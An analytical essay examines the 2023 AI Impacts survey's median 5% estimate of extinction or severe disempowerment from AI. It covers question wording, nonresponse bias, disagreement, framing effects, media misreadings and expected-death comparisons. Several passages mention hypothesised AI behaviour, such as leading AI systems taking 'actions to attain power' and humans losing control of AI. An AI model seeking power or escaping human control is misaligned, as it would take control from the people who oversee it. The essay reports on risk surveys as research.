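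Those are good reasons to think a researcher who answers 5% usually believes the risk is higher than one in a million, but weaker reasons to think the researcher believes it is 5% rather than 1%. Grace knew of only one study that had observed the lightning effect. Repeating it with AI researchers would show how firmly they hold their estimates.

### Extinction and severe disempowerment

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* names only extinction, whereas none of the four survey questions is about extinction alone.

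Severe disempowerment can be very different from extinction. Suppose billions of people live in reasonable comfort, but AI systems make every important decision and nobody can ever take that power back. A respondent could well count this as permanent and severe disempowerment, even though nobody has died. Others might reserve the phrase for something much closer to extinction, such as a few thousand survivors with no hope of recovery.

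Two researchers could both answer 5% even if one puts the chance of extinction at 4% and of severe disempowerment at 1%, while the other puts them at 0.2% and 4.8%. Their estimates of extinction, the risk named in the 2023 statement, would differ by a factor of 20.

Grace chose the broader wording because she was interested in outcomes that would effectively end humanity, even if some people survived. She concedes that the survey didn't measure how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction, but she sees some evidence that the share is low. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in written comments, and in her experience AI researchers more often express concern about issues other than extinction. She therefore thinks that summarising the results as a "risk of extinction" can mislead people, perhaps more than they would expect, because "extinction" may bring different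 causes to mind.

Grace's team has itself used "extinction" as shorthand for questions about extinction or disempowerment. The article by Grace and colleagues presents the three questions under the heading "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?", and AI Impacts' results page lists them under "Human extinction". Both give the full wording, but a hurried reader could easily miss it. The headlines about a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity left out disempowerment.

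Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the "extremely bad" futures respondents imagined involved extinction or severe disempowerment, because the median for "extremely bad" was close to the medians for the questions about those outcomes. This comparison can't separate extinction from disempowerment, because every specific question combines them.

If a respondent puts the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 5%, their estimate for extinction alone can't be higher than 5%. The same limit applies to the group's median, so the median estimate for extinction from AI advances would have been 5% or less if AI Impacts had asked about extinction by itself, but how much less is unknown.

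For their forecasting study, Karger and colleagues asked participants in 2022 how likely AI was to cause literal human extinction by 2100. The AI experts among them gave a median of 3%. There were few experts, and the 95% confidence interval for their median ran from about 0.5% to 10%. The question also had a deadline, and the experts were recruited differently from the survey's respondents, so the gap between this 3% and the survey's 5% doesn't measure the probability that survey respondents gave to disempowerment.

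The survey's 5% is a poor number to attach to the 2023 statement, because it covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and the statement is only about extinction. A newspaper that reports "experts warn of extinction and put the chance at 5%" is applying the estimate to a narrower outcome than the survey asked about. Respondents who feared disempowerment more than extinction might still have signed the statement, because many of the same precautions would help with both.

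### The estimates from 2016 to 2023

The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys. Their median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023.

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome held steady between 2022 and 2023, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Both figures fell even though the open letter asking for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction, which might have spread alarm among researchers, appeared between the two surveys. ChatGPT was also released in that time.

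Respondents' combined forecast for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence also moved earlier, from 2060 to 2047, in a little over a year. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The answers to the general question don't show greater worry, although an earlier date should worry people more if they think AI is dangerous mainly because there is too little time to prepare.

The answers to the specific questions, however, barely changed between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues report that the mean estimate for extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances went from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean for loss of control went from 20.5% to 19.4%. If researchers had become less concerned in general, these numbers should have fallen too, although the 2022 groups were small, so a modest change could have gone undetected.

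Differences between the surveys might account for some of the fall in the mean estimate. In 2022, AI Impacts invited authors from only NeurIPS and ICML, but this probably had little effect, since authors from those two conferences answered much like everyone else in 2023. The higher dropout rate in 2022 may matter more. Only 73% of the people who started that survey finished it, compared with 95% in 2023, and the published 2022 results include answers to the general question from 559 of the 738 respondents. If unworried people were more likely to drop out in 2022, that year's mean would have been too high, and the actual fall would be smaller than it appears. AI Impacts also changed the order of some questions.

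The surveys also don't show whether the statements changed anyone's mind, because AI Impacts compared two groups of researchers and didn't follow the same people over time. The statements might have alarmed some researchers and irritated others into giving lower answers. The surveys can rule out only a large rise in the typical estimate with much confidence.

A survey run in 2019, between the first two AI Impacts surveys, found a lower median. Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2016 AI Impacts survey, wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 (about 20%) took part. Grace and colleagues report that the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, and describe the result as broadly in line with their own.

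The difference between 2% and 5% is significant here because the higher number is two and a half times the lower one, and the two teams surveyed similar groups of authors about the same five outcomes. Researchers' estimates may have fallen in 2019 and then recovered, or the median may be unstable because so many people choose small round numbers. The claim that AI researchers have consistently put the risk at 5% is true only of the AI Impacts surveys.

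The 2024 survey might have shown whether the estimates rose as AI systems improved, but its results had still not appeared by 25 March 2026. On Manifold, a website where people bet on future events, users could bet on whether the survey's median would rise above 5% in *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024). Because the results were still missing on that date, the question's creator decided to extend its deadline.

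Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey by another team favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That result is about what researchers want, so it can't extend the series of extinction estimates. But it is a reason not to present the 2023 numbers as researchers' current opinion, especially after three years of rapid progress.

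### Disputes about the questions and the funders

Some AI researchers think the questions encouraged alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, an assumption that not every researcher accepts.

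This is a fair criticism of the general question. A respondent who thinks there is a 10% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 50% chance of disaster if they do, would answer 50% while putting the overall risk at 5%. But the three specific questions don't assume that the machines will exist, and their medians were the same or higher, so that assumption can't have produced the median of 5%.

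Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that respondents had to speculate about extinction without knowing how it would happen, what the AI could do or when it would exist. Grace replied that it is important to know whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. That justifies raising the subject, but van Erven's complaint about vagueness is still valid, because two respondents may both answer 5% while thinking of very different events.

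Dietterich also doubted that most respondents analyze the risk carefully before they answer, and the survey didn't require them to defend their estimates. Grace largely accepts this in her FAQ. She recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates that call for more dedicated study, and warns against acting on the exact numbers. Her main claim is only that the survey disproves the old assertion that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk.

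Critics also worry that AI Impacts would design a survey to produce high estimates because of who funds it. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research in the journal article, and AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Effective altruism is a movement that aims to use resources to do as much good as possible, and many of its supporters regard AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

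Grace replies that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone. Much of the survey's funding went to respondents, and she says it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to introduce some. She told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think.

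Her answer deals with deliberate distortion. The team also registered its planned analysis in advance and published the anonymised answers, so outsiders can check the calculations. Shared interests could still affect the survey unintentionally, because people who spend their careers thinking about extinction will naturally write more questions about it. Readers can at least judge those questions, which they can't do with the opinions of people who never replied.

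### Who answered and who stayed away

About 15% of the researchers with working email addresses answered the survey. Grace and colleagues defend this response rate by comparing it with those of other surveys. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, and its results suggested a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. By that standard, 15% is respectable. But other surveys may have nonresponse bias too, so a normal rate doesn't show that the answers are representative.

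The team's more useful check was to look up public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. The two groups differed in several ways:

- People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- Women were 66% as common, though they made up only about a tenth of either group.
- Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invited author.
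- People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average.

These differences affect the results only if the groups also hold different opinions. Respondents from industry and academia had the same median extinction estimate, 5%. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. The median was 10% among people who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in Europe or North America, so a survey with more researchers who studied in Asia might have produced higher estimates.

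Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey because she rarely answers emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects that surveys like this attract junior people, who receive fewer emails, and people keen to have their voices heard. The citation figures support her guess about junior people. However, AI Impacts found that seniority made little difference to opinions on most measures. Among all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 59% of those with at least 1,000 citations and 56% of those with at least 10,000.

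Respondents who had worked in their current field for 20 years or more gave slightly lower estimates. Only 48% of them gave at least 5%, so the median for this group was below 5%. The difference may be due to chance, but it is in the direction Mitchell suggested.

Demographic comparisons can't settle whether people worried about AI risk were more likely to answer. Two men of the same age and country, with equally successful careers, might hold opposite views about the risk, and only the worried one might reply. Grace admits people who work on AI safety were probably overrepresented. Some of them were enthusiastic about the survey, and a handful wrote to make sure their colleagues had been invited.

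She gives several reasons to think this had little effect on the median. The invitation was vague, and people who opened the survey and left could have seen only the first three pages of questions, the third of which mentioned extinction. Very few people quit after starting. When asked how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, only 10% of researchers chose "a great deal", the answer one would expect from someone who works on AI safety.

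Her best evidence is that the median for extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had given the subject "a little" or "very little" thought. Someone who has only discussed AI risk in a few conversations probably didn't take the survey to promote a cause. Removing committed activists would therefore leave the median at 5%, so they can't have produced it by themselves.

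The self-selected Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed gave a mean estimate of 50.5% before the talk, about three times the mean for the AI authors. This difference suggests that AI Impacts did not get a similar sample.

Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median of 9%. If they were more likely to answer, they would have raised the mean and the share of high estimates, even though the overall median stayed at 5%. Among people with little interest in the subject, those who answered may also differ from those who didn't. Some who didn't answer may have found the topic too silly to spend 16 minutes on, even for $50.

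The organisers' affiliations raise a similar problem. In 2022, Grace tried invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. Every combination had a response rate of about 8% or 9% before the later reminders. She acknowledges that this wasn't a careful experiment. Even a careful one would need to compare respondents' opinions as well as response rates, because a logo could attract ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptics without changing the rate.

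Some people decline to take part because of their views, as Dietterich did in 2023. In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts included a link where people who declined could explain why. Twelve people used it, and two said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. One feared that it would help people argue for slowing AI down. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are far too few to estimate how common this is, but Grace thinks it is probably rare.

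The published numbers can be used to estimate how much bias it would take to change the main result. On the general question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have done the same, a gap of about nine percentage points, then fewer than half of all invited researchers would have given at least 5%, and the true median would be below 5%.

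Respondents and non-respondents would have to differ more for the true median to be zero. At least 64% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome some chance, and the share among non-respondents would have to be below about 48%. Non-response could also have made the survey's median too low. If 52% of non-respondents would have put the chance at 10% or more, compared with 38% of respondents, the true median would be at least 10%.

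Grace's checks make it hard to believe that the typical AI researcher sees no risk and that the answers of alarmed respondents hid this. The checks aren't precise enough to exclude a gap of nine points, so a true median of 2% or 3% remains possible. To learn more, Grace suggests paying some researchers much more than $50 to respond. If the extra money persuaded reluctant researchers to answer and their estimates matched everyone else's, there would be much less reason to worry about those who didn't respond.

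## What a median of 5% and a wide spread say about agreement

Even if the researchers who ignored AI Impacts' invitation would have answered like those who replied, a field-wide median of 5% wouldn't show whether AI researchers agree with one another.

Imagine two groups of 100 researchers. In the uniform group, everyone puts the chance of extinction at 5%. In the split group, 45 people say 0%, 10 say 5% and 45 say 30%. Both groups have a median of 5%, because the split group's 50th and 51st answers, ranked from lowest to highest, are both 5%. But the mean is 5% in the uniform group and 14% in the split group, and nobody in the uniform group gives 10% or more, compared with 45% of the split group.

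The split group's median is also fragile. If six of the ten people in the middle changed their answers to 30%, the median would rise to 30%, and if they changed them to 0%, it would fall to 0%. In the uniform group, six people could change their answers to anything and the median would stay at 5%.

The real answers look much more like the split group's. On the question about "future AI advances", the mean was more than three times the median, and 47% of respondents gave 10% or more. The real answers also reach much higher. Kauk reports that they ran from 0% to 100%, and about one respondent in twenty gave 70% or more. The standard deviation was 23 percentage points, compared with 14.5 in the split group.

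### Agreement on a number, a threshold or a possibility

Researchers could agree about extinction risk by giving nearly the same number, by all putting the risk above some threshold, or by all accepting that nobody can rule it out. Grace and colleagues published the most detail about answers to the general question, on the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, so those answers are the best ones to check for each kind of agreement.

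| Estimate of an extremely bad outcome | Uniform group | Split group | 2023 survey, general question |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5% but under 10% | 100% | 10% | about 20% |
| At least 5% | 100% | 55% | 58% |
| At least 10% | 0% | 45% | 38% |
| Above 0% | 100% | 55% | at least 64% |
| Mean estimate | 5% | 14% | 9% |

Respondents clearly didn't agree on a number, since 42% gave less than 5%, about 20% gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38% gave at least 10%. So at most about 20% gave exactly 5%, the median answer.

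A majority of respondents (58%) put the risk at 5% or more, but only a minority put it at 10% or more. Respondents are not close to unanimous on either threshold. Two respondents picked at random have about a 51% chance (0.58² + 0.42²) of falling on the same side of the 5% line, and a 53% chance for the 10% line. An even split would give 50%.

Grace and colleagues stress that a majority gave at least a 5% chance on all four of their questions. This follows from the medians, since a median of 5% or higher means that at least half of the answers were 5% or higher. The share of respondents who gave at least 1% would be more informative, because agreement might be much broader at a threshold well below the median.

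Researchers can most easily agree that the risk can't be ruled out. Grace and colleagues report that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. The share who gave some probability to extremely bad outcomes is at least that high, since others may have ruled out only the extremely good ones. Up to 36% may have entered zero for extremely bad outcomes.

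Some respondents who answered 0% probably didn't mean that extinction is impossible. Katja Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that she wouldn't be surprised if many answers of 0% and 1% stood for tiny fractions of a percent. If she is right, nearly all respondents might accept that extinction is possible. But they would be agreeing on very little, since even a researcher who puts the chance at one in ten million accepts that.

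Respondents also disagreed about earlier steps on the way to a catastrophe. AI Impacts asked roughly 650 of them how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. One trait, "take actions to attain power", matters in a well-known argument that AI could cause extinction. It was the only trait that the median respondent gave less than an even chance, and Grace and colleagues found no consensus even on that. No more than 55% of respondents chose "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any of the eleven traits.

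Many respondents seem to know that their colleagues disagree with them. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist, 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot". AI Impacts didn't ask the same question about extinction.

### Disagreement between people and uncertainty within one person

A wide range of answers shows that people disagree, but it doesn't show how sure each of them is. If 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 50%, they agree completely, even though each is very unsure what will happen. The mean is also 50% if half of them say 0% and half say 100%, but then everyone is certain and the group is as divided as it can be.

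A standard formula in statistics separates individual uncertainty from disagreement. If an event has probability *p*, the variance of whether it happens is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain. For a group of people with different estimates, the variance calculated from their mean estimate equals the average of their individual *p*(1 − *p*) values, which measures how unsure they are, plus the variance of their estimates, which measures how much they disagree. The total is 0.25 both when everyone says 50% and when half say 0% and half say 100%. It comes entirely from individual uncertainty in the first group and entirely from disagreement in the second.

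The 1,321 respondents who answered the question about AI advances are in between. Their mean of 16.2% gives a total of 0.162 × 0.838, or about 0.136. Their standard deviation of 23 points gives a variance of 0.23², or about 0.053. Disagreement therefore makes up roughly 39% of the total, and the respondents' own uncertainty makes up the other 61%. Finding out which respondent had the best estimate would, on average, still leave most of the uncertainty.

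The general question shows this individual uncertainty more directly, because each person had to divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

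About 33% of all respondents (48% of the 68% who were optimists) expected AI to turn out well on balance but still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. They make up more than half of the 58% of all respondents who gave it at least that chance. Researchers therefore can't be sorted into optimists and people who worry about extinction, since a person who signs a risk statement could easily be both.

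Grace and colleagues write that some of the biggest areas of consensus concerned "how wide-open possibilities for the future appear to be". The figures support this better than any shared estimate of the risk. But this consensus isn't complete, because some respondents gave 0% and others close to 100%.

### How considered is an answer of 5%?

Everything so far assumes that people who answer 5% believe something close to 5%. One reason to doubt this is that 5% is a convenient number. A researcher who thinks the chance is "small, but not negligible" and has no model to calculate it from will probably choose among 1%, 5% and 10%, so an answer of 5% might represent a belief anywhere from about 2% to 8%. Rounding could also help explain why the median was the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, since a modest change in belief might not have moved many people to a different round number.

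Many respondents also hadn't thought much about the subject. When AI Impacts asked how much thought they had given it, the lowest option, "very little", came with the example "I can't remember thinking about this." Grace rightly argues that committed activists didn't produce the result, since the median was 5% among people who had given the subject little thought. But that median also suggests that people give numbers like 5% when they have no settled opinion.

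Elsewhere in the survey, about 200 of roughly 2,750 respondents gave impossible answers about when AI would reach various milestones. Their probabilities fell as time passed, but a milestone can't become less likely to have happened by a later date. The team removed these answers. Most respondents made no such error, and AI Impacts had tested its questions by asking people to think aloud while they took the survey, so there is no reason to suspect widespread confusion about what the questions meant.

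The strongest reason for doubt is an experiment by Karger and colleagues on college graduates, not AI researchers. When 912 graduates answered in the usual way, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 2%. In the follow-up, people from the same sample answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing ten examples, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Their median answer was 1 in 30 million.

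If AI researchers' estimates fell by the same factor of 600,000, their median of 5% would become about 1 in 12 million. It would then be hard to say that the survey found any concern about extinction.

However, Karger and colleagues both gave people examples and changed the form of the answer, and either change could have caused the drop. Examples such as a newborn becoming president may have lowered the answers, just as a box for a percentage may push people towards whole numbers. To separate the two effects, researchers could show one group the same examples written as percentages and ask another group for "1 in X" without any rare examples.

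Grace replies that people could have entered 0% or 1%, and that the lower answers may be no more reliable than the usual ones, even if other researchers reproduce the effect. If thinking about rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, she would also expect people to cut their estimates drastically as they learned more about AI risk, because they would come across such comparisons along the way. But in her survey, the people who had thought most about the subject gave slightly higher estimates.

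This last argument is weaker than it looks. Many people think a lot about AI risk because they were already worried, so their higher estimates don't show how further thought would change everyone else's.

Grace and colleagues suggest that AI researchers' expertise and training in mathematics may make them less susceptible than the college graduates were. But the form of a question affected AI researchers too. Some respondents were given a probability, such as 50%, and estimated when high-level machine intelligence would be that likely to exist. Others were given a number of years and estimated the probability. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. A factor of two is far smaller than a factor of 600,000, but it concerns a different question, so nobody knows how much AI researchers' extinction estimates would change with the form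 of the question.

It seems fair to read an answer of 5% as meaning roughly that the risk is low but too high to dismiss. The answer is precise enough to tell the respondent apart from someone who answers 0% or 50%, but not from someone who answers 2%, so calculations that depend on the exact figure deserve little trust.

### Common misreadings of the 5% figure

News reports often present a median as a shared belief. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* is typical. That headline would suit a group in which everyone answered 5%, but most of the real respondents gave some other number. A more accurate headline would be "Half of AI researchers surveyed see at least a 5% risk of extinction or similar disaster".

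The article's opening sentence gives the result as a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". AI Impacts asked about human inability to control AI, but the median answer was 10%. The reporter combined the 5% from one question with the cause from another.

Gizmodo also reported that roughly half of the optimists gave a "non-zero" probability of human extinction. In fact, 48% of them gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Optimists who gave 1% or 2% also count, so the true non-zero share is probably higher than half. This mistake makes researchers look less worried than they were, so not all of the article's errors exaggerate the danger.

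The median of 5% is a probability, but it is also easy to misremember as the share of researchers who expect extinction. In the split group, the median is 5% and nobody expects extinction, since the highest estimate is 30%. In the survey, about 5% of respondents to the question about AI advances put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 70% or more, so at least that many considered it more likely than not. That this share is close to the median is a coincidence. The median would be the same if these respondents, the most worried in the survey, had all answered 10%.

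*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the treaty proposal from November 2025, makes a subtler mistake. It opens with the claim that many experts think there is "around a 10% chance" that AI will cause human extinction, citing the 2023 survey, a Wikipedia page about such estimates and a collection of quotations from leaders. Many survey respondents gave 10% or more, but some of them answered 30% or 70%. The Wikipedia page and the quotations cover people who chose to speak publicly about the risk or attracted attention when they did, so they are weak evidence of how common any estimate is.

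### Is there a "broad consensus"?

Four people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the treaty proposal. They acknowledge in the introduction that experts "differ in their assessment of the situation", and two pages later they assert a broad consensus that misaligned AI is a significant threat. Experts could disagree about the size of the risk and still agree that it is significant, but evidence is needed to show that they do.

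The proposal directly cites *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*, as evidence of the consensus. Its 25 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell, and Jan Brauner, who also worked on the AI Impacts survey. Their agreement matters because several of them are among the most respected people in the field. But they chose one another as co-authors, so their agreement doesn't show what the rest of the field thinks.

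The proposal then quotes the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which has many more supporters but the same problem. The statement also doesn't mention misaligned AI, so people who fear only misuse can sign it.

The survey is the only source the proposal cites here that could measure opinion across the field. The question about human inability to control AI would have supported the proposal better than the 38% finding, because it is closer to the problem of misalignment. On that question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, but people don't normally call such a bare majority a broad consensus.

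Grace and colleagues describe an earlier survey in which Michael and colleagues asked 327 researchers in computational linguistics in 2022 whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Only 36% agreed, and 64% disagreed. The survey covered a narrower field and took place before the release of ChatGPT, and some of those who disagreed may have thought that a 2% chance was too low to count as plausible. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a consensus, at least at that time, that the threat was significant.

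The numbers show only that concern about catastrophe from AI is common among AI researchers, and that about half of them put the risk at 5% or more. Many more researchers might agree that the threat "should be addressed", but to find out, a survey would have to ask what they want people to do as well as how likely they think catastrophe is.

### Why close agreement among language models proves little

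If the survey's respondents had agreed, their answers might have looked like those of the 241 language models in Kauk's study, which clustered around 10%. The models came from 33 developers, and Kauk asked them the survey's question about AI advances word for word, five times at each setting.

The models also gave similar answers about the cause. Given four options, they chose loss of control over AI 88% of the time, competition between developers or countries 10% of the time, and malicious use close to 0% of the time.

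This agreement would be impressive if the models were independent experts, because errors tend to cancel out when many people estimate something separately. With 241 independent estimates and a standard deviation of 4.6 points, the average would have a standard error of only 0.3 points, which is more precision than anyone could seriously claim about the probability of human extinction.

The errors cancel only if they are independent, and the models' errors almost certainly aren't, because developers train the models on much of the same text. Of the models' explanations, 18% included references to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. If the training text overstates or understates the risk, all the models may repeat the error, and asking another thousand wouldn't correct it. Models trained on the same text could also agree closely whether or not that text was right.

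Newer models' estimates agree even more closely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points among models released on or after 5 March 2026, compared with 5.5 points among earlier ones. But Kauk also asked each model for a 90% confidence range for the true probability, and the upper ends of these ranges were higher for newer models, indicating more uncertainty in their individual answers.

The models' answers also vary with price, which Kauk uses as a rough measure of capability. The estimate for a typical model rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. Kauk considers whether more capable models understand their own abilities better, but notes that the results don't show this.

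A wide spread doesn't prove that the median is wrong. Grace and colleagues point out that few respondents can be close to the truth when their answers differ widely, but the average of many rough guesses can still be fairly accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports some evidence for this from the 2022 tournament that Karger and colleagues ran. On questions whose answers are now known, the median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation.

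Those questions concerned the near future, and many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued. The median forecasts were only slightly more accurate than a forecast of no change, and there was no evidence that they beat a forecast that extended existing trends. The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about existential risk. A good forecasting record therefore doesn't help us decide whether to believe a researcher who answers 0% or one who answers 70%.

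## Whether a small probability supports a high priority

A researcher who answers 5% thinks AI probably won't cause extinction. The same researcher may still want governments to work hard on preventing it, and could defend that view with this argument:

1. A typical AI researcher puts the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at about 5%.
2. The loss would be at least as large as that from a pandemic or a nuclear war.
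3. Effort now could make it less likely.
4. A problem deserves priority if its expected loss is large and effort can reduce it.
5. So a typical researcher has reason to accept the 2023 statement on extinction.

The "typical" respondent here is the median respondent to the 2023 survey. Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so it is zero for respondents who entered a probability of zero, and the argument gives them no reason to sign a statement on extinction risk.

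### Counting expected deaths

If eight billion people are alive, only their lives count, and the whole 5% refers to literal extinction, the expected loss is 400 million deaths. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that the COVID-19 pandemic killed 14.9 million people, directly or indirectly, in 2020 and 2021 (*14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2022). Extinction from AI would have the same expected toll if its probability were about 0.19%, or roughly 1 in 540 (14.9 million divided by eight billion). WHO's range of 13.3 to 16.6 million deaths gives a probability between 0.17% and 0.21%.

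A researcher could estimate the risk at far below the survey median and still consider it as serious as Covid-19. The experienced forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 0.38%, or about 30 million expected deaths, which is twice the pandemic's death toll.

If four fifths of the 5% is severe disempowerment without deaths, however, the chance of extinction is 1% and expected deaths drop to 80 million. If permanently losing control of the future would make each life a tenth worse, the 4% chance of disempowerment adds the equivalent of 32 million deaths.

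Timing matters too, because the later a catastrophe comes, the more people alive today will already have died of other causes. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses 40 years as the average remaining lifetime. On that figure, the share of today's population still alive will average about 40% over the next century. A 5% chance of extinction over that century, equally likely to come at any point, therefore means 160 million expected deaths among people alive now.

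| Assumed probability and timing | Expected deaths among people alive today | Compared with Covid-19 in 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% extinction, soon | 400 million | 27 times |
| 1% extinction and 4% disempowerment without deaths, soon | 80 million | 5 times |
| 0.2% extinction and 4.8% disempowerment without deaths, soon | 16 million | About the same |
| 5% extinction, at any time in the next century | 160 million | 11 times |
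| 1% extinction, at any time in the next century | 32 million | Twice |
| 0.38% extinction, soon | 30 million | Twice |
| 0.38% extinction, at any time from 2022 to 2100 | About 15 million | About the same |

Comparing a century of AI risk with Covid-19 is slightly unfair, since the pandemic's toll came in two years. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* puts the historical frequency of such pandemics at about one a century, so a single Covid-19 is a reasonable benchmark for that period, though a century might bring several.

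Nuclear war is a harder test. Shulman and Thornley think the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century is around 3%, and they assume it would kill at least five billion people. That gives 150 million expected deaths, without adjusting for timing. By this measure, extinction from AI is worse than nuclear war if its probability is 5%, but only about half as bad if its probability is 1%. So if "alongside" in the 2023 statement means "about as large as", whether the statement is right depends on how much of the 5% is the probability of extinction.

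None of these figures includes people who haven't been born yet. Counting them would raise the stakes enormously, but many people reject the idea that it's a great moral loss if future generations never exist. Shulman and Thornley also worry that governments that accepted this idea would have to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. A researcher who cares only about people alive today can use the argument without accepting or rejecting the idea.

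### Can anyone multiply a guess?

The calculation is only as reliable as the probability used in it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes the best case for leaving such numbers out of policy. Car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact from physics and thousands of small impacts. Nobody has a comparable record or theory for extinction from AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the estimates as guesses. They point out that in the 2022 tournament, after months of trying to persuade one another, a quarter of the AI experts still gave 12% or more and a quarter gave 0.25% or less.

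Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good forecasting record would help. Imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives an answer below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to establish that the other is better. A forecaster with an excellent record could therefore give rare disasters many times their true probability. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, an employee of the forecasting website Metaculus replies that probabilities let people track who makes accurate predictions about AI progress. That is a good reason to forecast progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but it doesn't answer their point about extinction.

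A better reply is that the argument doesn't depend on an accurate probability. Shulman and Thornley note that a risk often only has to "exceed some low value". With Covid-19 as the benchmark and no delay, that value is 0.19%, so the survey's 5% could be 27 times too high and the expected death toll would still match the pandemic's.

The error could be much bigger than that. The experiment with college graduates suggests that the survey's 5% might shrink to 1 in 12 million. Expected deaths would then be fewer than 700, and it would be absurd to give AI the same priority as nuclear war on that basis.

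But doubt about an estimate doesn't by itself justify treating the risk as zero. If a researcher gives a 90% chance that the tiny figure is right and a 10% chance that 5% is right, her overall estimate is about 0.5%, or 40 million expected deaths. She would have to be more than 96% confident in the tiny figure to get below the Covid-19 benchmark.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object that this gives too much weight to any number someone invents. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody should take it seriously without evidence. A researcher also needs some reason to have even 10% confidence in the 5% estimate. She might have one, such as a view about how hard it will be to control very capable systems, but the survey had no question about respondents' reasons.

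The standard also depends on how the probability is used. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly concerned with governments that restrict people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, and they think governments must be able to justify those restrictions to the people they affect. A researcher deciding whether to sign a one-sentence statement doesn't need to meet that standard. Even for governments, uncertainty can count against inaction as well as action. One reader commented under the essay that if the forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary.

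Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that people who manage risks often have to work with contested probabilities. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The managers couldn't avoid a decision by waiting for a better number, because not launching was also a decision. The engineers knew far more about shuttles than anyone yet knows about superintelligent machines, but Price considers this a difference of degree.

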